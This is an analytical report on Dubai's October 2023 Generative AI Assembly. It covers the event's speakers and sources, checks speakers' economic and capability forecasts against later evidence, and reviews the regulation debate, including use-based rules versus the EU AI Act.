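# The Dubai Assembly for Generative AI, October 2023

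## What was the Assembly, and who took part?

The Dubai Assembly for Generative AI was a two-day government conference in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), on 11 and 12 October 2023. It covered generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. The Dubai Future Foundation (DFF), the city government's body for foresight and technology trials, organised it. Officials, consultants and technology executives spoke in the auditorium of the Museum of the Future, while companies and government departments ran workshops at AREA 2071, an innovation hub in the nearby Emirates Towers. On the first day, DFF announced an alliance of technology companies, and Digital Dubai, the authority for the city's digital services and data, presented a city-information chatbot.

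OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eleven months before the Assembly, and it gained its first million users within five days. The Dubai Future Foundation's *Shaping Future Economies, Regulation, and Application* (the "session report" from here on) opens with these facts and is the main source for what speakers said at the Assembly. The government announced the event on 25 July 2023 in Dubai Protocol's *Under directives of Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai Assembly for Generative AI* (2023). Officials said they chose the subject because of growing global interest in the technology, and they promised discussion of data misuse, intellectual property and transparency.

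### Why Dubai held it

The Assembly was the second in a series. In September 2022 DFF held the Dubai Metaverse Assembly, about shared virtual worlds and the blockchain-based services known as Web3. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Assembly for Generative AI to convene top global experts*, 600 technology experts took part in it, more than 40,000 people followed it online, and 15 initiatives and strategies came out of it. DFF then decided to hold an assembly every year on whichever technology was most prominent. That was the metaverse in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, so the choice of subject is weak evidence of any long-considered judgement about AI. The subject did not keep changing, though, as DFF's series continued with the Dubai Assembly for AI in April 2025. The Dubai Media Office counted more than 10,000 participants and visitors over that week.

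The Dubai Future Foundation's other stated reason was that the city's government both provides and regulates services in most sectors, so its departments are under pressure to keep up with new technology in both roles.

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI) was one response. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai's crown prince and the chairman of DFF's board, launched it on 8 June 2023 to help government departments adopt AI. DFF gives it three tasks: training government staff to use generative AI, drawing up policy and ethics for it, and finding uses that departments can turn into pilots (small, time-limited trials). The Dubai Media Office's launch statement, *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence*, lists targets of 1,000 trained employees from more than 30 government entities, "dozens" of pilots, and support for more than 20 start-ups. At the launch,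 the crown prince also encouraged employees in every department to start using generative AI tools.

The decision to adopt the technology had been made four months before the Assembly opened. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI) had set up AI task forces inside departments in August and opened an eight-week accelerator that matched departments with AI companies in September, according to its *DCAI Impact Report* (2024). The departments lacked an overview of the field, according to DFF, whose team searched internationally for organisations and people who could give them one.

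### The programme

The main programme had five themes: an introduction to the technology ("Generative AI 101"), its effects on particular sectors, the role of governments and regulators, its relation to other emerging technologies, and the competition between big technology companies and start-ups. DFF uses the same five themes, worded more generally, as the template for each year's assembly.

The session report covers 22 main sessions, thirteen on the first day and nine on the second. Half were keynotes. The sessions were short, which left little time to develop an argument or answer one. The Dubai Future Foundation's *Agenda* (2023) lists ten minutes for the opening keynote by Khalfan Belhoul, the foundation's chief executive, and fifteen or twenty for every other keynote in the report. Panels had thirty to forty minutes. The main hall finished at 14:30 on the first day, and the last session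 in the report for the second day ended at 13:25.

The workshops ran in parallel from ten in the morning. The two days' agendas list 30 in total, six of them closed to the public. Partner organisations ran many of these workshops. *Over 1,800 AI Global Experts to Demystify Generative AI*, a Dubai Future Foundation release from before the event, announced a closed session with Microsoft and Dubai Police on uses of generative AI for the police force, along with sessions by Meta on tools for responsible innovation, Deloitte on trust, and SAP on organisational change. DCAI shared a session on global trends and government initiatives with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Other workshops covered AI predictions for crypto trading and lessons from Formula 1 about data.

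The Assembly had three tracks, "educate, inspire, and contribute". Its director, Hamad Al Shirawi, said in Inc. Arabia's *Global Tech Giants Head to Dubai Assembly to Tackle AI Trend* (2023) that the event's partners would share successful uses of generative AI in the "inspire" track. Chiara Marcati, a partner at QuantumBlack, told the audience in the main hall that most applications fail.

The agenda also listed eleven exhibitions, though DFF's press releases gave the number as twelve. Several let visitors make pictures or portraits with AI. In the Human x AI Music Show, an 11-year-old Emirati pianist played a duet with an AI system while visual art was created in real time, according to DFF's *Dubai showcases creative potential of generative AI in art*.

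### Who spoke

DFF advertised more than 70 speakers. The session report lists 43 people for the main sessions, seven of whom were journalists who moderated. The table groups the other 36 by employer and counts each person once.

| Kind of organisation | Speakers | Employers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancies | 10 | McKinsey (5), PwC (2), Boston Consulting Group (2), Deloitte (1) |
| Large technology companies | 9 | Microsoft (2), Google Cloud, Meta, IBM, SAP, Nokia Bell Labs, Snap, HTC Vive |
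| UAE government | 5 | Digital Dubai (3), DFF, the federal minister of state for AI |
| Smaller ventures | 4 | Humanism (2), SuperWorld, Binj |
| Large local firms | 3 | Emirates, Careem, Talabat |
| Model developers and platforms | 2 | Technology Innovation Institute, Hugging Face |
| Associations and foundations | 2 | European Blockchain Association, World Ethical Data Foundation |
| Foreign regulators | 1 | UK Information Commissioner's Office |

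Consultants outnumbered UAE officials two to one and appeared in seven of the 22 sessions. McKinsey had more people on the main stage than any other organisation, including the host government's Digital Dubai. The second day opened with a panel whose three panellists and moderator all came from QuantumBlack.

The day before the event, officials named its strategic partners in Dubai Protocol's *Dubai Assembly for Generative AI begins tomorrow* (2023). They were Digital Dubai and six outside companies: Meta, Microsoft, PwC, SAP, Deloitte and QuantumBlack. All six companies had a place in the main programme, and together they supplied 12 of the 36 speakers. They sell AI products or advice about AI, and they were addressing a government that had just told its departments to adopt AI. That is a good reason to check their forecasts, though it doesn't make what they said wrong.

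The session report lists no main-session speaker from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose ChatGPT was the reason for that year's generative AI theme. Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, was there. Alessio Bagnaresi of Google Cloud presented some of DeepMind's work, and Evelyn Miller, a policy executive at Meta, presented Meta's Llama 2 model. Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share open models, took part by video. Going by job titles, only two main-stage speakers held research posts: Ebtesam Almazrouei of the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi laboratory behind the Falcon models, and Sean Kennedy of Nokia Bell Labs. Someone from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind may have spoken in a workshop, but the session report does not cover the workshops and the agenda gives only their titles.

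Some people on the published programme probably never appeared in the main hall. The agenda lists a keynote by Sara Hooker of Cohere, a Canadian model developer, at 12:10 on both days, which clashes with the minister's session on the first day. It also lists a talk by Hava Siegelmann, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, at the same time as Almazrouei's. Neither woman is in the session report, and the clashes look like leftovers from an earlier draft. The speakers officials had announced from Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA are missing from the report too. DFF's advance release listed an Amazon speaker on the aviation panel, but on the day the panel included a McKinsey partner instead. Without Siegelmann, the main sessions had no university academic, although DFF lists academia in the session report among the groups its speakers came from.

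The panel on whether regulators could handle generative AI had one regulator. Stephen Almond of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data-protection law, was the only foreign regulator.

### How many people came

Officials gave two attendance figures, 1,800 and 2,200, mostly because they gave them at different times. The Dubai Future Foundation (DFF) forecast 1,800 before the event, and its staff repeated that number in a statement on the first day, too early for a final count. The business magazine Inc. Arabia also printed 1,800 in *Assembly for Generative AI Kicks Off in Dubai*, but the same sentence has the session and exhibition totals from DFF's statement, so the figure is hardly independent. On the closing day, the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed heralds ‘new era for humanity’* gave 2,200. DFF's *Event Outcomes* (2023), a short leaflet of figures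 and quotations (the "outcomes document"), gives "more than 2,200".

The later figure is therefore the better one, but DCAI went back to "1800+" in its November 2024 impact report. The caption beside the number repeats the headline of the Dubai Future Foundation's (DFF) advance release almost word for word, so someone probably copied the old forecast. DFF's event page, *Dubai Assembly for Generative AI* (2023), also still gives the 1800+ figure.

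None of these documents explains how attendance was counted. The total could be registrations or people who actually attended, and it may or may not include those who came only for a workshop. *Dubai calls for united global front to develop and regulate generative AI* (Cabral, 2023), a report on the first day in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, gives no attendance figure. DFF's headline also overstates the attendees' expertise by calling them "1,800 AI global experts", since 24 of the 30 workshops were open to the public.

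There are minor differences in the session counts. DFF promised more than 20 main sessions and more than 25 private ones, gave a total of "around 45" during the event, and reported 20 main and 30 private sessions in the outcomes document. Counting entries in the session report and the agenda gives 22 and 30.

### What kind of record the session report is

Nearly all the evidence about what speakers said comes from the organiser. The session report gives each main session a page with the speakers' names, a key message, a summary of one or two paragraphs and sometimes a quotation. There are no transcripts, and the report includes no questions from the audience.

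Some passages in both documents are plainly garbled. A quotation under Miller's session gives Meta "300b+ users", more than thirty times the world's population. The outcomes document describes the Falcon model as having "180 billion variables" and learning from "3.5 trillion codes". The usual terms are parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). In its conclusion to the session report, DFF promises ten themes but lists nine, and the heading about regulation is above a paragraph about collaboration and open-source software. A single striking phrase from either document is therefore weak evidence unless another source supports it.

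The session report also relies heavily on McKinsey. Its first chapter, a general introduction to generative AI, cites only McKinsey web pages. The chapter includes McKinsey's estimate of the technology's economic value and QuantumBlack's five-stage method for delivering client projects. It also lists four things an organisation needs besides a model: data architecture, cloud infrastructure, a usable interface, and changes to processes and staff roles. Marcati named the same four in her keynote, so the list reflects McKinsey's view in both the introduction and the session summaries, rather than a separate government finding.

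On the last page of its report, DFF thanks only one company, McKinsey, for taking part and "providing sector insights". Only the second chapter, on DFF's reasons for holding the Assembly, has a named author, Ghaith Rahman, a senior project manager at the foundation.

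## What did speakers predict generative AI would do, and were they right?

Speakers at the Assembly correctly predicted the technology's direction, and AI reached some of the abilities they forecast much sooner than they expected. Their economic figures are less reliable. Consultants and banks had estimated what generative AI might be worth if organisations adopted it widely, and speakers and officials often repeated those estimates as forecasts.

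### The case for adoption

In a session called "Gen AI Today, AGI Tomorrow", Stephen Anderson and Ali Hosseini of PwC set out to launch a virtual company in Dubai within moments, using several AI tools for business strategy, product design and technical development. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) They then discussed three levels of adoption, which the Dubai Future Foundation lists in its session report as AI augmentation, AI automation and AI "at the core". The panellists said the tools give people a starting point, not a final product, according to Inc. Arabia's *Dubai AI Assembly Kicks Off Today*. The foundation mentions no test of whether the company's plan was any good.

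Ali Dalloul of Microsoft presented Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel and the company's other office programs, and compared AI to the mechanisation of labour in the Industrial Age. As evidence, he said ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in three months, compared with seven years for the internet and 16 for mobile phones. These figures appear in the Dubai Future Foundation's *AI set to increase productivity, foster creativity and scale human abilities*. The comparison favours ChatGPT because anyone with a browser could use it for free, whereas the internet and mobile phones first needed new networks and devices.

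Alessio Bagnaresi of Google Cloud presented more results. He said the bank HSBC had cut false alerts by 60% with Google's anti-money-laundering software, and that the hospital company HCA Healthcare was piloting Google's AI in emergency rooms. He also described flood forecasts, the monitoring of Unilever's palm-oil suppliers, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Several of these aren't generative AI. Software that flags suspicious payments or predicts floods is "traditional" AI under the definition in DFF's introduction, so the only percentage he gave for a customer's results is weak evidence about generative AI.

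The local companies were further behind, or at least gave less detail. Adel Al Redha, chief operating officer of the airline Emirates, wanted generative AI to personalise bookings and answer customers' questions in real time. The Dubai Media Office adds that Emirates was using such technology to change how it trains cabin crew, but gives no results. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, used generative AI to raise its staff's productivity and test new ways of dealing with customers. Talabat, a food delivery company, used AI to analyse the text of restaurant menus.

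Chiara Marcati of QuantumBlack argued that most applications fail because organisations concentrate on the model and neglect everything around it. She advised starting with small projects tied to a real business problem. Her colleague Eoin Leydon, speaking about the life sciences, expected efficiency gains within 12 months, followed by innovation and growth.

Later evidence supports Marcati's warning. In a 2024 McKinsey survey of 1,363 companies, 65% used generative AI in at least one part of the business, up from 33% ten months earlier, but only 5.2% attributed more than a tenth of their earnings to it, CFO Dive reported. A company could fall well short of that and still be glad it had bought the software. But most organisations still struggled to get measurable returns a year later, according to Fortune (2025). Ana Paula Assis of IBM blamed isolated pilots, among other things, and wanted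 companies to adopt AI throughout the business. Her advice conflicts somewhat with Marcati's to start small, though Marcati also told leaders to think big and act quickly. Both women worked for firms that sell help with AI adoption.

### Falcon

Ebtesam Almazrouei of the Technology Innovation Institute traced Falcon, the UAE's own model, to an Arabic language model that her institute introduced in 2022. According to her biography for the World AI Cannes Festival, she led the development of NOOR, an earlier Arabic model. The institute had released Falcon openly, and she suggested using it for drug discovery and personalised learning.

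DFF's description of Falcon has the right numbers but the wrong nouns. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the institute's team reports 180 billion parameters and more than 3.5 trillion tokens of training text. The team also ranked the largest Falcon among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large, though slightly behind the Google model. This was the developers' own ranking, but Almazrouei had some grounds in October 2023 for placing the UAE at the frontier. Falcon's "multiple languages" were mostly European, however, and the institute didn't release a Falcon model for Arabic until May 2025.

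### Everyday tasks by mid-2025

PwC's forecast is the easiest to check because it included a timeframe. On 11 October 2023, Hosseini predicted that generative AI would be able to automate a large share of everyday work in 18 to 20 months, or by April to June 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE* (2023). The Dubai Future Foundation's outcomes document made the forecast bolder, predicting that AI would do such tasks "autonomously" and on a large scale, including booking flights and generating reports. The headline of Arab News' *AI to automate substantial portion of tasks within 20 months* (2023) changed the forecast from what AI would be able to do to what companies would have it do.

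The part of the prediction about reports came true early. In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web for several minutes or longer and writes a report with citations. The reports can contain mistakes.

PwC's prediction about flights is harder to judge. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a web browser, came out in January 2025 and could navigate a travel site. OpenAI at first offered it only to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, and users had to take over to log in and enter payment details. Operator scored 38% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people score about 72%. By PwC's deadline, an agent could complete most of the steps in booking a flight under a user's supervision, but agents were not yet booking flights autonomously on a large scale.

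Officials in the UAE expected agents too. In February 2025, according to The National (2025), Wael AbuRizq, an AI adviser to the Abu Dhabi government, said the government's services were moving from language models to "large action models" and that 300,000 people had used its AI assistant within two months of launch. That figure doesn't show how many people left the assistant to finish a task on its own. In April, just as PwC's window opened, a speaker quoted in The National's (2025) coverage of Dubai AI Week still said only that the technology "may" allow digital twins that hold meetings and manage basic tasks.

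Agents have since improved a great deal. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test, but took roughly 40 minutes per task, which is still slow for work such as filling in a form. The two versions of the test differ, so their scores are not directly comparable. Hosseini was right about the technology's direction, but his date was too early for anything like unsupervised travel booking at scale.

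### The top 25%, and living forever

In his opening keynote, Khalfan Belhoul, chief executive of the Dubai Future Foundation, said AI would "compete with the top 25% of people in various tasks before 2040", 40 years earlier than previously anticipated. This wording comes from the foundation's release about the alliance. Inc. Arabia quotes him as saying "the top 25% of the smartest people", which would be a much higher standard.

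The forecast comes from McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI? An early view in 15 charts*, published in August 2023. It also refers to the top 25%, 2040 and 40 years. McKinsey expected AI to compete with the top quarter of people on every ability in a list that included creativity, logical reasoning, and social and emotional reasoning. The 40-year acceleration applied only "in some cases". Belhoul omitted that qualification and replaced the list with "various tasks".

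The second change affects whether the forecast was right. If "various tasks" means some tasks, the forecast came true about 14 years early. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of problems that professional mathematicians find difficult. Far fewer than a quarter of people could attempt those problems.

McKinsey's broader version of the prediction is still unresolved. Latent Space's testers, who had early access to GPT-6 Astra, judged it a fully capable AI engineer, but that is only one occupation. A mathematics test doesn't measure creativity or social and emotional reasoning. Even on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer work, the model fell some way short of full marks.

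The same evidence is relevant to Hosseini's remark that AGI was imminent and no "distant dream". Latent Space reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said AGI had arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. He had a product to promote, and there is no agreed test for AGI. Still, three years after the Assembly, Hosseini's prediction looks more accurate than the view that AGI was distant.

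Belhoul predicted that in 2050 "humans as computerized brains could live forever". He didn't explain how in anything DFF published, and the progress of chatbots is no evidence for it, since writing fluent text doesn't require copying anyone's brain. He also predicted that robots would provide emotional support in 2050, but care homes were already using Paro, a robotic seal from Japan, for this in the 2000s.

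### Trillions

Four sums of money came up at the Assembly or in the coverage of it. All four are estimates of what might happen.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | McKinsey | Value of 63 uses of generative AI across the world, if organisations adopt them |
| $200–340 billion a year | McKinsey | The same for banks, if they adopt the uses fully |
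| $7 trillion | Goldman Sachs | Rise in the world's yearly output, built up over ten years |
| $23.5 billion a year by 2030 | Strategy&, part of PwC | Economic benefit to the Gulf states |

Belhoul told the audience that generative AI "will add" $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy. That figure was the top of McKinsey's range, but McKinsey had written "could", and Belhoul left out its condition about adoption. The National more cautiously reported a business opportunity of "as much as" that sum.

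The figure for banks changed more. DFF's session report quotes McKinsey's $200–340 billion, but its outcomes document says QuantumBlack promised banks up to $400 billion, which the Dubai Media Office called "additional revenue". McKinsey was estimating value, most of it from higher productivity, and a bank that answers customers more cheaply doesn't necessarily take in more money. Neither document explains the $400 billion, and only the lower range has a source. QuantumBlack's speaker on banking may have had a newer estimate, or someone may have copied the wrong line from McKinsey's report, where $400 billion is the low end of the range for retail and consumer goods. Banks have seen some of the benefit. A report by Dubai's financial centre found measurable productivity gains in customer service, lending and software development, according to Pinsent Masons' *DIFC report highlights AI regulatory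 challenges for UAE financial markets*. But the consultancy BCG still describes the value of generative AI in retail banking as "under-realized".

Costi Perricos of Deloitte gave the $7 trillion figure, crediting it to Goldman Sachs and saying it would take a decade, according to Aletihad's *Climate action to benefit most from AI boom*. DFF left out the decade in both its documents. It also wrote of "1.5% growth" in productivity, where Goldman Sachs meant an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth each year. Over ten years that compounds to about 16%, so DFF's wording makes the forecast look much smaller than it was.

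McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, the source of the $4.4 trillion, also estimates that the technology could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth through 2040. Compounded from 2023, this comes to roughly 2% to 11% in total. DFF's documents don't mention this much smaller number.

McKinsey and Goldman Sachs estimated the effects of using AI, but so far the effects of spending on it are easier to see. Researchers at the New York Fed wrote in Liberty Street Economics (2026) that the major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025. They found that demand from AI was already pushing up the price of consumer electronics.

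Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argues that American productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 and that the "harvest phase", when the gains from using AI arrive, has begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He bases this on the J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity, while companies spend on reorganising themselves, and raises it later. If he is right, weak figures from the early years are a poor guide to the eventual gains. But the growth he cites covers only one year and could have other causes.

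The Gulf estimate runs to 2030, so nobody can check it yet. It is based on an assumed return of $9.90 in economic growth for every dollar invested, according to AGBI, a business news site covering the Gulf.

### Jobs

Nearly everyone who spoke about jobs was reassuring. Anderson said AI would transform jobs rather than eliminate them, Hosseini promised new ones, and Perricos said AI was "not going to be the end of our workforce". Marcati cited surveys in which business leaders said they would use the time AI saved for more valuable work rather than to cut staff, though leaders have obvious reasons to say that even if they do plan cuts.

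According to Inc. Arabia, Dalloul said 49% of people feared AI would take their jobs, and 70% of "these people" wanted AI at work once someone had explained its true role. Both percentages match Microsoft's own Work Trend Index for 2023, but his claim that people changed their minds doesn't. In that survey, 49% of respondents worried about being replaced and 70% would hand as much work as possible to AI. Both figures describe the same group of workers, many of whom must have held both views at once.

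DFF also misreported McKinsey's estimate of how much work AI could take over. It wrote in the session report that AI could automate "50 percent of the activities currently occupying 70 percent of the global workforce". McKinsey had written that current technology could in principle automate activities that take up 60 to 70% of employees' time, up from its earlier estimate of half. The session report's wording seems to merge the two estimates. McKinsey expected half of today's work activities to be automated sometime between 2030 and 2060.

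For whole economies, the reassurance has held up so far. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found practically no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), the Federal Reserve governor Barr said that US unemployment was close to its normal long-run level in February 2026. He also said that employers had added almost no jobs, on balance, over the previous year, but the labour force had barely grown either, so this isn't clear evidence of harm from AI.

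The averages may hide losses among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. They tried to account for other changes in those years, including a slump in technology hiring, by comparing workers within the same company. No speaker in DFF's summaries distinguished between new and experienced workers.

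PwC's later research also gives less cause for optimism than its panel did. The UAE edition of PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that jobs in which AI does the basic work and leaves the expert tasks to people make up 22% of those advertised and are thriving, while jobs in which AI takes on the complex work make up 52% and are falling behind. The figures count job advertisements, which can shrink without anyone being dismissed, but they are hard to reconcile with a general promise that AI and people will work side by side.

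Dubai's government has also changed its tone. In April 2025, its economy department forecast that AI might soon automate up to a quarter of existing work tasks, and half of them in some industries within five years, according to Khaleej Times' *Soon, AI will be able to perform 25% of work tasks* (2025). Even so, 75% of the 1,286 employees across the region surveyed for PwC Middle East's *Middle East workforce embraces AI alongside prioritising job security and skills development* (2025) had used AI in their jobs in the past year, and 85% said job security was their top priority when considering a new role.

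## What did speakers say about risk and regulation?

Speakers at the Assembly wanted rules for generative AI, but they also worried about having too many. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, made the boldest proposal, which was that governments should regulate what people use AI for and stop trying to regulate the technology itself. This approach suits most of the risks speakers named, but it works less well for models whose general abilities are dangerous. The UK government put that problem at the centre of its AI conference three weeks later.

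### "You can't govern AI"

Al Olama spoke on the first day, in conversation with Eleni Giokos of CNN. "You can't govern AI. It is impossible," he said, according to *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (Cabral, 2023). His reason was that AI is "not one tool or capability". He said a self-driving car needs very different rules from a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) or a computer vision system. Fast Company Middle East's *Gen AI is not a silver bullet to society's problems* reports that he thought governments could still write rules for each use, and that he gave the regulation of electricity as an example.

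Al Olama also wanted countries to agree on AI governance sooner than they had on climate change. World leaders took decades to agree on a limit of 1.5 degrees for global warming, and he said that waiting 20 years to govern AI would be a catastrophe. Dubai Future Foundation's *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, the official statement on his talk, quotes him calling the current global discussion "a non-starter". The foundation's release for the international press, Business Wire's *UAE Calls for Global Consensus on AI Governance*, omits the sentence "You cannot govern AI" from the same quotation.

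He had already made the international part of this argument in May, saying in The National's *UAE AI minister calls for global coalition to police artificial intelligence* (2023) that countries must not wait for business leaders such as OpenAI's Sam Altman.

The minister was less definite about what the catastrophe might be. He gave the example of military drones, which he thought could work well but would be "a big issue" if they went wrong. He said the range of dangers was too enormous to pinpoint. Cabral mentions human extinction, but only as background from other people's warnings.

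Al Olama's examples don't quite fit his conclusion. A large language model is a technology with thousands of uses, not a single use like driving a car, so a rule for language models is already a rule for the technology. The climate comparison is also awkward, because countries could agree on one temperature limit for the whole problem, but under his approach they would have to agree separately on cars, medicine, weapons and other uses, which could easily take longer. In the published accounts of the talk, he didn't name the uses countries should start with.

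### What other officials and companies wanted

Khalfan Belhoul of DFF also wanted countries to start at once. He called for "joint alliances to design and develop the most effective and resilient regulations", AGBI reported. But he talked about regulating "something as big as AI", which Al Olama, the foundation's deputy managing director, called impossible the same day. They may have meant much the same thing in practice, since Belhoul's keynote was about pilots and sandboxes, which are supervised trials that let a company test a product before the full rules apply. DFF also presented its new alliance of technology companies as a route to "innovative regulation".

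Mostafa Zafer of IBM agreed with the minister almost word for word. "It's not about the governance of technology," he said. "It's about the governance of use cases." He said the main difficulties for organisations were explainability, ethics, bias and trust, and presented Watsonx, IBM's platform for running and governing AI models. Rules on how AI is used put much of the compliance work on the organisations that deploy it, the customers IBM was addressing.

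Evelyn Miller of Meta wanted governments to set "a common AI standard" and focus on gaps in existing frameworks. She also argued for open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and said developers had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 more than 30 million times. On safety, she mostly discussed work on the model itself. Meta's testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming. Miller said the testing team should be diverse and should keep checking whether its fixes work. Meta also publishes a guide to responsible use, but it can't make people follow the guide once they have downloaded a model.

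Moza Suwaidan of Digital Dubai said, "Governments are enablers, not operators." She expected enablement and regulation to matter more in future than running services. But on the same day, her colleague Matar Al Hemeiri unveiled Dubai AI, a chatbot that Digital Dubai itself would run. A government that both operates and regulates chatbots has a conflict of interest, which the summary of her panel doesn't mention.

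### The regulators' panel

Stephen Almond of the UK Information Commissioner's Office began with the definition of AI. He said regulators around the world were worrying about "what it would even mean to regulate AI" because people disagree about what counts as AI, Cabral reports in *Why global regulators are in a quandary on how to govern AI*. Regulation could cover ordinary software if the definition is broad, or miss next year's products if it is narrow.

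Almond's second difficulty was the supply chain. One company may collect the text a model learns from, a second may train the model, a third may adapt it for medicine, and a hospital may offer it to patients as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, it isn't obvious who should be held responsible. Almond thought data collection was the most important part of the chain. Cabral adds that some technology companies may have been holding back innovations because they were unsure of the rules.

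Companies were already settling some questions of responsibility by contract. A group of programmers had sued Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and OpenAI for $9 billion, alleging that the coding assistant Copilot relied on pirated software. In September 2023 Microsoft promised legal protection to customers sued for using its AI services. This shifted responsibility from those customers to Microsoft without any new law, but only for the claims it had agreed to cover.

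The panel's clearest example compared a cinema's chatbot with one that gives medical advice. The Dubai Future Foundation doesn't record which speaker chose it. If the cinema's chatbot gets a time wrong, someone misses a film, but a medical chatbot's mistake could injure a patient. The same language model could run both, so rules for the model that are strict enough to protect patients would burden the cinema.

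Akram Awad of Boston Consulting Group said 193 countries had signed up to UNESCO's text on the ethics of AI, which he called "a foundation". But he thought it "almost impossible" to apply such principles independently of a country's culture, society and economy. Two governments can both endorse fairness but disagree about whether a particular insurance price is fair.

Cabral called the UNESCO text a treaty, but it is a non-binding recommendation that all 193 member states adopted in November 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. UNESCO's members had asked for an instrument "in the form of a recommendation" two years earlier. The mistake matters because Al Olama and Belhoul were calling for international agreement, and no country was legally required to follow the broadest agreement mentioned on the panel.

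John Marshall of the World Ethical Data Foundation wanted a "culture of responsibility" at every level of an organisation, and industry bodies to provide assurance. He discussed explainability, the ability to give reasons for what an AI system does, alongside enforcement and linked it to individual rights. For example, someone refused a loan by a bank's software can't challenge the decision without knowing the reasons for it. Large language models can't easily meet this standard, because their developers can't fully trace why a model gives a particular answer. Marshall's wording left some room for that, since he said companies should know "in some sense" what the consequences of their technologies will be.

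### Synthetic data and the other risks

Younus Al Nasser, who runs Digital Dubai's data and statistics arm, called the privacy of personal data the main global concern about generative AI. He proposed using synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. For example, a hospital could give a developer invented patient records with realistic ages and illnesses, without sharing any real patient's file. Al Nasser said synthetic data could also ease regulatory problems and supply data where collecting it in real time was too complex. He showed applications with Dubai Airports, Dubai Police and the city's electricity and water authority.

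Synthetic data helps protect privacy but doesn't guarantee it. Software that learns from real records can reproduce some of them, especially unusual ones. This risk grows as the synthetic data more closely matches the original. Synthetic data also doesn't protect the personal details that people type into a chatbot. The Dubai Future Foundation calls it a "paradigm shift" in the session report but gives no measurements of privacy or accuracy from the three Dubai projects.

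Speakers named several other risks, usually in a sentence or two.

| Risk | Who raised it | Remedy they suggested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | Sean Kennedy (Nokia Bell Labs), Ebtesam Almazrouei (Technology Innovation Institute) | Human involvement; unbiased training data |
| Copyright | Costi Perricos (Deloitte), Suwaidan's panel | Responsible use; cautious rules |
| False information and deepfakes | Perricos, Georg Wolfart (Snap), John Dabill (HTC Vive) | Human checking; ways to tell AI content from human work |
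| AI-powered surveillance | The panel on entrepreneurship | A long-term, safety-minded approach |
| Overregulation | Suwaidan's panel, the panel with Careem and Talabat | Regulation that leaves room for new companies |

Perricos gave the most concrete example, recalling AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump being arrested that he said had fooled many news agencies, according to Arab News' *Generative AI should not be feared despite risks* (2023). He concluded that a person has to check what the software produces. This is reasonable advice for a news agency, but it can't stop someone who makes a deepfake to deceive people.

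DFF's introduction to the session report also lists cyber-attacks and the energy large models consume. Nearly all these risks depend on how someone uses a system or on the data that went into it, which is probably why rules for particular uses appealed to the audience.

### Are rules for uses enough?

The two chatbots are a good argument for regulating AI by use. Health authorities already know how to judge medical products, so they can assess a chatbot without waiting for a definition of AI. The rules also last longer, since a safety standard for medical advice doesn't go out of date when a new model appears.

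The main objection is that some dangers come from what a model can do, whatever its developer intended. A model trained to write ordinary software may also be good at breaking into computers, and people who want to use it for that will not apply for approval of their use case.

European lawmakers took this objection seriously. The European Union's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, but it also places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic" risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is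 higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The use-based half of the Act has been slower to take effect. An amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that mostly depends on what a system is for, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay doesn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but Lawfare also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget of the office responsible for those powers inadequate.

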